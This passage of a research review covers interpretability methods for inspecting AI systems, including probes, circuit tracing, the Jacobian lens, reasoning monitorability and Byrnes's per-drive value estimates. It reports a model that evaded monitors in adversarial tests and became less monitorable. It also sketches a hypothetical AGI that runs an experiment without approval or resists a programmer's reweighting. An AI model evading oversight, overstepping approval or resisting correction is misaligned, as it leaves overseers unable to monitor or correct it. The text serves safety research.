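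These findings are compatible because researchers usually predict each neuron from a weighted combination of a network's units. Fitting can select whatever is useful in the network and ignore the rest, including the parts responsible for the errors. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that fits with many dimensions can exaggerate a network's resemblance to the brain. So an AGI could predict recordings from human brains very accurately and still classify things in ways that would surprise people.

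### Learning from a child's experience

Most vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, which are quite unlike what a baby sees. To get more realistic data, researchers fitted three children with head-mounted cameras for one or two hours a week, from about 6 to 32 months of age. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the resulting SAYCam dataset contains about 500 hours of video, including 221 from a child known as S.

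In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video frames from part of S's recordings, paired with what adults were saying at the time. The network learned to give a frame and an utterance similar representations if they had occurred together. The data had no labels linking words to objects, but the network learned to match many everyday words to the right things, including some examples it had not seen before. This shows that fairly general learning methods can learn some human concepts from a small part of one child's experience. If S was awake for 12 hours a day, the 221 hours cover only about 2% of S's waking life over that period, and people had transcribed only about a quarter of the videos.

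In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, which let them repeat the work with all three children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) also trains models on SAYCam, using longer video clips and image sequences as well as single frames with speech.

The speech in these recordings makes it easier for a network to learn human concepts. When a parent says "ball" while a ball is in view, the word marks out a category that people already use. An AGI raised among people would have the same help, but less of it once it started working on problems that nobody had described.

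S could also reach for the ball, drop it, and be pleased or disappointed, while the network received only the video and words. These experiments therefore test what a learner can learn from human-like data without human actions or drives. A brain-like AGI would act and receive rewards, so it might form concepts that the network could not. Its rewards could also direct its attention to different things from those that interest a child.

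### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It used the results to improve a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves. During play, it combines this network with a search through possible continuations. Because it learns from its own actions and plans ahead, it resembles a brain-like AGI in ways that a language model trained on human writing does not. If human concepts appear in its network, it can't have copied them from people.

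McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They had plenty of labels because older chess programs contain code for calculating many of these concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They trained probes for each concept on each part of the network, at many points during its training.

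The probes could reconstruct many of these concepts from AlphaZero's activity, often more accurately than probes applied directly to the position of the pieces. The network had therefore partly calculated them. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important much later.

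The match was incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues did not establish that AlphaZero uses "king safety" in the way a player does.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its activity for directions associated with a planned sequence of moves, and preferred directions that involved few units. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

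For each remaining concept, the researchers chose chess positions that illustrated it and presented them as puzzles to four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row, as part of a plan to regroup its pieces on the other side.

All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its choices. This is a step towards predicting what a system will do in a new situation, and it supports Wentworth's expectation that people could understand an AGI's new concepts.

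The experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were teachable, so they would have discarded any that were too hard to pass on. They also taught only four students, all among the best chess players in the world. The study compared each player's results before and after the teaching, so some of the improvement might have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

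The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions, which suggests a way around the problem of the salesperson whose skills nobody can describe. An inspector might learn to recognise an AGI's concept by studying enough cases of it, even if nobody could put the concept into words. But while chess players can check a move by playing the position out, an inspector would find it much harder to check whether they had correctly learned an AGI's concept for judging people's motives.

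### Data, objective, architecture and learning rule

Some of the influences that shape people's concepts would also shape a brain-like AGI's, as would some that shape the concepts of existing networks. To predict its concepts, researchers need to know which influences matter, but most of these experiments changed several at once.

Training data is the easiest factor to vary. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that it has a large effect on how well a network matches the brain. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a set of natural images intended to be closer to what people encounter, matched human similarity judgements very poorly, so more realistic images are not enough by themselves to produce a good match. The child's-view experiments also changed the data, but did not test whether the same network would have learned less human-like concepts from an equal amount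 of ordinary video.

The objective clearly matters too, since retraining the same models to imitate human judgements made them agree with people much more. This is the cleanest comparison here, but it shows only that networks can learn which things people consider similar when trained on people's judgements, not that an agent with human-like drives would arrive at those similarities by itself. AlphaZero comes closer to testing this, since it and its human opponents both aim to win, but they also share the rules and board of chess.

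Architecture may explain some of the similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training, and found an average similarity of 0.864 between the untrained models and 0.612 between the trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have another source. Some of it may be the inflation Gröger and colleagues described, which would make the effect of architecture look larger than it is. Inspectors could infer little about an AGI with a different architecture from any similarity that did come from a shared one.

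None of these experiments varied the learning rule while keeping the rest the same. The trained networks all learned by some form of gradient descent, whereas a brain-like AGI might use a rule closer to the one in the cortex. Researchers could test the effect of the learning rule by training two copies of a network on the same recordings and objective but with different rules, then comparing both with human judgements.

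## What has been read out of transformers and reinforcement-learning world models

Knowing that a network's concepts resemble human ones doesn't tell an inspector what the network is computing at a particular moment. Researchers have mostly studied this in transformers, so those results are the standard of comparison for a brain-like AGI. A smaller group has examined reinforcement-learning agents, some of which have a separate component that predicts what will happen next. These agents are much simpler than Byrnes's design but closer to it than a language model is.

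### Tracing one computation

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. A sparse autoencoder can list the features active at one point, but it doesn't show how earlier features produced later ones. Researchers use transcoders for that. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

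Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. To explain a language model's response to one prompt, they:

1. replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features;
2. freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, so that the features affect one another through simple sums;
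3. add an error term at each word and layer for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce;
4. calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output;
5. remove the negligible contributions and interpret what remains.

The result is an attribution graph. Suppose a model has to name the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and its "France" feature receives an input of 8. The graph might attribute 6 of this to a "Paris" feature, 1 to a "country" feature, −1 to an "Italy" feature and 2 to error terms. An inspector could conclude that the model used Paris as an intermediate step, but a quarter of the input would come from error terms, which represent what the transcoder missed. The graph also wouldn't explain why attention moved information where it did, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

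### What the graphs leave out

With the error terms included, the replacement model always gives the same output as the original on the prompt in question, so the match is no evidence that the features capture the computation. A fairer test removes the error terms. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of unofficial notes on the method, the largest replacement model then chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

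Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features can also omit a lot. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that scores such circuits by their faithfulness, roughly the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. The circuits that people interpreted scored 0.21. They were smaller than the best-scoring circuits, so the researchers had to give up some faithfulness to get circuits they could understand.

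A graph can give the right answer while misrepresenting how the model reached it. Suppose a model infers Paris from the Eiffel Tower in one layer and France from Paris in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder could learn a feature that activates on "Eiffel Tower" and outputs "France" directly, which would leave Paris out of the graph. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logic network whose workings were known in advance. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage the shortcut, because the penalty is smaller for one feature than for two. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the omission could matter a great deal if the missing step were a prediction that the model's supervisor would object.

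The features also depend on the autoencoder's training run. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two inspectors could therefore start with different sets of features for the same network.

### Comparison with simple probes

If an inspector already knows which concept to look for, the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a probe trained on labelled examples. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in 2025 on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Classifiers that combined autoencoder features from many tokens appeared to have an advantage. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that this apparent advantage shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information from many tokens. According to the survey, other studies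 differ in too many ways for the choice of baseline alone to explain all their disagreements.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update reporting "negative results" for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it was giving this research a lower priority.

These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence against using them to discover unknown ones. A probe cannot discover concepts because someone has to choose its labels first. A safety team looking for deception would probably do better with a probe, but a team trying to learn what a chemistry AGI had discovered over the past year would have no labels to train a probe with.

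### Labels written by language models

An autoencoder produces too many features for people to label by hand. In the usual procedure, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes, software collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model explains what they have in common. Researchers can then test the explanation by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active.

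There is no single accuracy figure, because scores depend on the network, the features and the test. In an early attempt in 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 means the activity predicted from the explanation matched the real activity perfectly. This result probably understates what is possible today, because superposition makes single neurons harder to label than sparse features, and the models that write the labels have since improved.

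A label can score well on a test even when it describes a feature poorly. Suppose a feature responds to cake, but the labelling model labels it "food". In a test with equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate the feature, predictions based on the label might be right for 90% of each group. But if the feature is active in only one ordinary text in a thousand, then among a million texts the label would correctly pick out 900 of the 1,000 that activate it, along with 99,900 that don't. Less than 1% of the selected texts would activate the feature. For rare concepts, which include most of the dangerous ones, inspectors would need to test labels on a realistic mixture of texts.

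### Looking for words the model might say

One recent method avoids much of the labelling problem by starting with words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in a language model's activity affects the words it might produce, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Leaving out a normalisation step, the calculation is:

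word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer's activity, and W is the part of the model that converts that activity into word scores.

The averaging matters because activity can have an effect that is specific to one context. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a number is prime, activity representing "prime" will make "yes" more likely. Averaging over many other prompts should mostly remove that effect while preserving any general tendency to say "prime".

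In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently calculate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although neither word was in the copied sentence. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

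They then tested whether these word directions had a special role. The part of a concept's representation that could be built from a few word directions accounted for only about 6% or 7% of its variance. Swapping this part for its counterpart in another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with only 5% for swapping the much larger remainder and 88% for swapping the word directions themselves.

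The lens also found signs of misbehaviour, showing "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. This would help a safety team, which could search for a named concept without first collecting examples of it.

However, the word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, and the model could use information outside them. When it continued a past-tense passage, it chose suitable verbs although "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events had taken place. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using it. The salesperson's implicit heuristics might influence every sentence without any corresponding word appearing in the lens.

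Readings from about the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable, and the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using these representations still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Anyone inspecting the word directions would therefore see something important but miss most of what the model was doing. The tests were mainly on Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

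The results give some support to Cannell's idea of monitoring an inner monologue. If a brain-like AGI could talk, its developers could calculate how its activity affects its future speech in much the same way. But a language model learns by predicting words, so its training unusually strongly favors thoughts in a form that can affect words. An AGI that learned mainly by acting might do more of its reasoning in other forms.

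### Written reasoning

Language models also produce reasoning that people can read directly. In 2025, researchers at several organisations, including OpenAI, called reading it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the newer, more capable GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, it avoided detection when testers encouraged it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the accompanying technical document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

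Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and judged it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. A model can thus become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. This is a problem for inspectors, who need monitoring partly to check whether the model really is better behaved. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

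Changes in design could further limit what can be learned from a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until models could reason at length without writing anything down, though they did not necessarily think looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. If models no longer needed to write out their reasoning, transformers would lose one of their main interpretability advantages over a brain-like AGI.

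### Tools for agents with a world model

Many world models in reinforcement learning include a decoder that turns imagined states into pictures. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a paper on vehicle navigation, argues that these pictures let developers see what the agent expects and work out whether a failure came from a bad prediction or a bad choice. The argument is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how much the pictures help. Pictures also leave out anything without a visible form, such as a debt.

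Some world models have no decoder. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard interpretability software fits these systems badly because it is built for sequences of tokens passing through layers of attention, and has no way to represent actions, steps in an environment or imagined futures. Researchers therefore rewrite the same analyses for each new design, which makes their results hard to compare.

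The team blames the software for this and offers WorldModelLens as a remedy. It requires every model to provide four functions, which encode an observation, move to the next state, create a starting state and sample from the possible states. Functions for drawing pictures, predicting reward or choosing actions are optional. A probe or an intervention written for the four required functions can then work on any model that has them, although sharing a tool doesn't make the models' concepts more alike.

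So far, the team has demonstrated WorldModelLens in depth only on I-JEPA, a joint-embedding model that predicts an abstract representation of the missing parts of a picture instead of their pixels. They checked whether the parts of the picture that received the most attention also influenced the prediction most. The two rankings agreed weakly at best, and only one of four layers showed even modest positive agreement, so attention, though easy to display, was a poor guide to what influenced the prediction.

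According to provisional figures, keeping the software ready to inspect I-JEPA slowed each step by about 12%, while recording everything made a step take nearly seven times as long. A developer who could record all of an AGI's activity might therefore choose not to do so continuously.

### Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the games' memory and trained linear probes to predict them, using 10,000 frames per game.

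The table gives the best results for Breakout as R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are weak evidence of what the models learned, since probes could read both from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative. Both models made its position much easier to read, but the probes still did poorly on its vertical position. An R² of 0.58 leaves a typical error about 65% as large as that from always guessing the average. More flexible probes barely improved this for IRIS. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98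 in DIAMOND.

Much of the information that probes found in IRIS was present before the transformer processed it. Probes for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.83 on the output of the component that turns frames into tokens, and at best 0.85 inside the transformer. The transformer may mainly learn how things move, and Zhang acknowledges that probes applied to single frames could miss this.

Zhang also changed IRIS's activity in Breakout by pushing it along the directions the probes had found. Harder pushes changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but it is rather weak evidence. A harder push in almost any direction might disturb the predictions more, and the paper describes no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball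 moved to the intended position, which would be a much better test of whether the direction represents ball position.

### Corrections that fade

Changing a world model is harder than changing a single answer, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections last. They edited three world models (DIAMOND, the recurrent DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM) using three simulated tasks. After a single edit, they let each model continue by itself for eight steps.

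As a reference, the researchers replaced part of the model's activity with what it would have been if the model had seen the real next observation, which an ordinary editor wouldn't have. The replacement improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, so it changed something the models used. In one example with STORM, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, the edited model was at 70.0% and an untouched copy at 61.3%, so the gain had shrunk from 24 points to 9.

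The team then tried ten editors that had to work out the correction themselves. When DIAMOND simulated the game Crafter, the reference improved the edited prediction by 15.2 percentage points and the next eight predictions by an average of 10.8. The best gains from any of the ten editors were 0.9 and 0.3 points, respectively. One editor beat the reference in DreamerV3 on a pole-balancing task, the only such case among the nine.

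These results show that finding the right edit is much harder than finding a place where an edit could work. They also make the test of changing a concept more demanding, because an inspector who suppressed an AGI's plan to deceive its supervisor would have to check whether the plan came back a few moments later. Where to look would depend on the design, because the lasting effects travelled through the newest picture in DIAMOND, through recurrent memory in DreamerV3 and through both in STORM. Training an editor on the later effects of its edits helped somewhat.

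A world model may also lack the variables an inspector expects. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *world2vec* that an agent can control its environment well without representing its dynamics faithfully. They propose a different training method that captures the dynamics with far fewer parameters. For an existing agent, though, a failed probe could mean that the agent represents the quantity in an unexpected form or doesn't represent it at all.

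### Planning in an agent without a world model

Dividing an agent into components can mislead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, so planning ahead is important. The agent had a recurrent network and learned which moves brought reward, but nobody gave it a separate world model or a planning procedure.

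Each of the network's three layers kept 32 numbers for each square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved the boxes. The agent seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. If a promising route turned out to be blocked, the agent switched to another. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the time to improve its plan.

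The researchers then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, changed the agent's activity so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never", and added a pattern pointing towards the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% with random patterns. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

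If engineers examined only the part of a brain-like AGI labelled "world model", they could miss plans being made elsewhere by a recurrent component trained by reward. This possibility also weakens the case for making an AGI safe by copying out its world model without its motives, since the copy might lack some of the AGI's knowledge about consequences.

The Sokoban agent, however, had no separate component for planning. An agent with a good world model would gain less from building a second planner inside another component, so the experiment gives engineers a reason to check for planning outside the intended part but doesn't show how much there would be.

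### How the two families compare

The Sokoban study is the clearest example of predicting behaviour from a system's internals, because its probes revealed routes before the agent took them. But the probes were compared mainly with predictors that used only the board, usually just a small patch of it. A person who was good at Sokoban could also predict many of the agent's moves. Attribution graphs explain a response the model has already given, and inspectors have to turn that explanation into a prediction about new prompts. Neither kind of study compared an inspector's predictions with those of someone who had only watched the system for a long time.

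Named concepts are easier to find in transformers than in reinforcement-learning world models. The Jacobian lens provides a direction for every word in the model's vocabulary, including abstract ones such as "secretly". Zhang's probes needed thousands of labelled frames to find a ball, and no comparable source of labels exists for an agent's idea of honesty.

Researchers have edited concepts in both transformers and reinforcement-learning agents with convincing results, swapping one sport for another in a transformer and making an agent take the long route. The tasks are too different for their success rates to be compared. The evidence is weaker for agents with explicit world models, where most edits had small or inconsistent effects. The best intervention on an agent used one with no separate world model, so it doesn't support separating the components.

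The comparison is also badly confounded. An Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, and researchers knew before they began that the ball and paddle mattered. A language model has to represent a large part of what people have written about. These differences make world models look more readable than they would be at the scale of an AGI.

Many more people have developed and tested interpretability tools for transformers than for world models. WorldModelLens, a tool for world models, is still early software with one detailed demonstration. Some of the weak results from world models may reflect immature methods. Transformers and world models also overlap, because IRIS and STORM both contain transformers, as does I-JEPA's predictor. A difference between two studies could therefore come from what the networks learned, their size, or the researchers' tools, and have little to do with whether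 the design included an explicit world model.

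## Reading what an agent wants from its learned value estimates

Someone who found the concept "debt" in an agent's world model would still have to find out whether the agent seeks or avoids debt. In Byrnes's account, that depends on the valence the agent has learned for the concept.

### Values attached to concepts

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines a person who becomes a moon enthusiast after hearing their greatest hero call the moon wonderful. They have learned no new facts about the moon, but they start collecting moon-themed cards and might volunteer as an astronaut. Byrnes explains this with a simple model in which the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If a poster has a valence of 0 and counts equally with the moon, raising the moon's valence from 0 to 8 raises the valence of the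 thought of a moon poster from 0 to 4, and it also changes the appeal of every other thought that involves the moon.

If this model is right, an agent's wants are a list of numbers, one per concept, which is far shorter than a description of everything the agent might do. But a valence of 8 on entry 7,312 means little until someone knows that the entry means "cake". The list also can't include anything the agent has never thought of. Byrnes points out that people don't say they liked their partner before learning that the partner existed.

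The value an agent assigns to an outcome can differ from the reward the outcome would bring. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, because reading about a drug doesn't train the Thought Assessors the way taking it would. An observer trying to predict his behaviour, as a safety team would want to do, would therefore do badly using his expected reward but well using his valence for cocaine.

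### How a concept gets its value

Concepts get their values through credit assignment, which in Byrnes's model mostly credits whatever thought is active when a signal arrives. Someone who wins a prize may credit either their hard work or the lucky underwear they were wearing.

Timing complicates the rule. If a pedestrian is punched in the back while thinking about last night's television, their attention has to move to the punch before the Thought Assessors update. Otherwise, thinking about the programme would make them expect back pain from then on. Nausea can also make people averse to whatever they tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites evidence that taste neurons stay marked for several hours after they fire. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a marker an eligibility trace.

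What each Thought Assessor can learn also depends on its inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but not the other way round. Byrnes suggests that the predictor of nausea may receive information about taste but not about sound. Programmers could similarly restrict a Thought Assessor's inputs to limit which concepts can acquire a given value.

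What an AGI wants also depends on the order in which it learns concepts. Suppose an AGI gets a reward of 10 whenever its work pleases its supervisor, and the first good predictor it learns is the supervisor's smile. The smile acquires a valence of 10. Later, the AGI forms the concept of work that solves the supervisor's problem, which predicts the reward equally well. But the smile already predicts the full reward, so the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0 and the new concept gains no valence. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to what psychologists call blocking. The AGI would still solve problems, but only while that was the best way to get a smile. The reward code is the same whichever concept the AGI learned first, so nobody could discover this by reading it.

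### A fixed list of questions

Each Thought Assessor's output has a fixed meaning, so people can read it as the answer to a single question, such as whether the current thought involves eating. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" and reserves "real interpretability" for the ability to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it does and why.

An AGI's programmers could choose which question each Assessor answers. Some Assessors might cover safety, such as whether a plan involves deceiving anyone, and others the task, such as whether the plan will lead to a better solar cell. Byrnes also proposes 30,000 Assessors just for monitoring, one for every word in the dictionary. Programmers would record their outputs for testing and debugging, but the AGI would not use them. He thinks even ten million Assessors might add only 1% to the computation the AGI needs, though he says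 he doesn't know.

This avoids having to name features after they are learned, because each Assessor has its name from the start. But someone or something still has to provide training labels that say which words apply to which thoughts. Errors would also add up across Assessors. If each of 30,000 Assessors wrongly responded to 1% of thoughts, the average thought would come with about 300 wrong words.

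Even a correct list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Supervisor", "customer", "deceive" and "warn" could describe a plan to warn the supervisor that a customer is deceiving them, or a plan to deceive the supervisor about a customer's warning.

### One value for each drive

The valence score can be made more informative without any new labels. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes noted that a single score shows only that a thought is good. An AGI might score a thought highly because the thought improves its reasoning or because it would disable its monitors. He proposed keeping the reward from each drive separate and learning a value for each drive.

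The method uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward that follows plus the estimate for the next situation. For drive c, the rule is:

V_c(s) ← V_c(s) + α[r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)]

Here s is the current situation or thought, s′ is the next one, r_c is the reward from the drive, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. In the earlier example, a bite of cake was worth 10. If 7 of that comes from the taste and 3 from eating with a friend, and γ = 0.9, the errors for raising the fork start at 6.3 and 2.7. If α is 0.5, the estimates become 3.15 and 1.35 after one cake, then 4.73 and 2.03 after two. They approach 6.3 and 2.7, which add up to the 9 that a single value would reach.

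The agent then combines the values to choose between thoughts:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

For a fixed policy, this sum equals the value of the weighted total reward, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent behaves as it would with a single value, but people can see where the value comes from.

Suppose a chemistry AGI has drives to make progress on its task, satisfy its curiosity and follow norms, each with a weight of 1. It can ask its supervisor to approve an experiment, or start it tonight without asking.

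| Plan | Progress | Curiosity | Norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Start tonight | 6 | 6 | −2 | 10 |

The AGI starts tonight instead of asking first, because starting tonight scores 10 and asking first scores 9. Compared with asking first, starting tonight gains 1 from progress and 4 from curiosity, and loses 4 on norms. A programmer who saw only the totals would not know that curiosity had outweighed the AGI's reluctance to break a rule.

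The breakdown works no matter how indirectly a thought is connected to a drive. A thought might score well because it uses a strategy that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proofs, which help with debugging, and so on through many more steps. Temporal-difference learning carries each drive's share of the value back along the whole chain, so a programmer could see which drive was responsible without understanding any of the steps.

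### Changing a weight

If the programmer halves the weight on curiosity, asking first scores 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 and starting tonight scores 6 + 3 − 2 = 7. The AGI's preference reverses immediately, without new training. With a single learned value, the programmer would have to change the reward and wait for the AGI to relearn its estimates. A simple learner would first revise its estimate for the last step before the reward, then for the step before that.

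Byrnes compares this to a car, whose wheels must respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel. He acknowledges that an AGI with plans for the future would, other things being equal, want to control the steering wheel itself. In the example, an AGI that foresaw the change might start the experiment early or try to stop the programmer.

The sum is exact only for the policy under which the agent learned its values. Suppose a project leads to a choice between a side experiment worth 10 in curiosity and a report worth 7 in progress. With equal weights, the AGI would choose the side experiment, so it values the project at 10 for curiosity and 0 for progress. If the programmer then halves the weight on curiosity, the project's score falls to 5, and the AGI prefers a rival project worth 6 in progress. But with the new weights it would choose the report, so the first project is worth 7.

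An outdated score can also make a plan look safer than it is. A plan may score well on norms because the AGI is expected to ask for permission at a later step. If programmers then raised the weight on progress so much that the AGI would no longer ask, the plan would keep its good score until experience corrected it.

Readers of Byrnes's proposal referred him to successor features, a method from André Barreto and colleagues. The method can store values for several policies, then use whichever scores best under the new weights. In the example, an AGI that also stored values for a policy of always writing reports would have scored the first project correctly.

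Changing the weights also leaves the AGI's habits unchanged, so the same thoughts would still occur to it. Byrnes thinks this is acceptable because new and clever plans are the most dangerous, and an AGI would almost certainly consult its values while making them. His argument is plausible for long plans, but less so for a routine action that has become harmful.

A weighted sum also lets an enormous score on one drive make up for terrible scores on the rest. Byrnes therefore suggests minimum thresholds, diminishing returns, or using the lowest score instead of the sum. These alternatives have their own problems when outcomes are uncertain. If a plan has an even chance of scoring 10 on progress and 0 on norms, or the reverse, its expected score on each is 5. Its lowest expected score is therefore 5, even though both possible outcomes include a score of 0.

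### Horde and reward decomposition

Roboticists had already built systems with a large number of separate value functions. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave a robot a collection of small learners that they called demons. Each demon learned a general value function, which predicts the future total of any chosen signal, not just reward. Its designer specifies four things:

- the policy the robot is to follow
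- the amount to add at each step
- when to stop counting
- the amount to add at the end

To ask how long the robot has before it hits an obstacle, the designer adds 1 for each step the robot drives forward and stops counting when the proximity sensor passes a threshold. One demon learned to predict this total accurately. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its predictions adjusted when the team moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, then to a wooden floor.

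Unlike sparse-autoencoder features, these demons have a meaning fixed in advance. A prediction of 40 steps is accurate if the robot's sensors then count 40 steps. A prediction of how many lies an agent will tell can't be checked this way, because no sensor can count lies.

Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. In one experiment, eight demons learned to maximise eight different sensor readings while the robot spun at random. Together they needed 100,000 steps, compared with about 25,000 for a single demon that controlled the robot as it learned. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) cites earlier work in which a mobile robot made thousands of accurate predictions about one policy at a time. The number of values is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though predicting from an AGI's thoughts would be much harder than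 predicting from a robot's sensors.

Reward decomposition is closer to Byrnes's proposal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a designer splits the reward into types with a clear meaning, so that the agent's value for each action splits in the same way. People can then compare actions by charting each one as a set of bars, one for each type. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars published a version in 2003, and researchers at first used the idea to speed up learning. From 2018, Martin Erwig and others used it to explain agents' choices.

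A similar technique worked in OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The system had extra outputs that predicted future events in the game, and its developers used them mostly for diagnosis.

### Whether the bars help people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of four objects it would attack at each of 14 decisions. Some then saw reward bars, some maps of which objects had most influenced the agent's estimates, some both, and some neither.

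At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen bars gave better descriptions on average than those who had not. But when the team compared individual groups, only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

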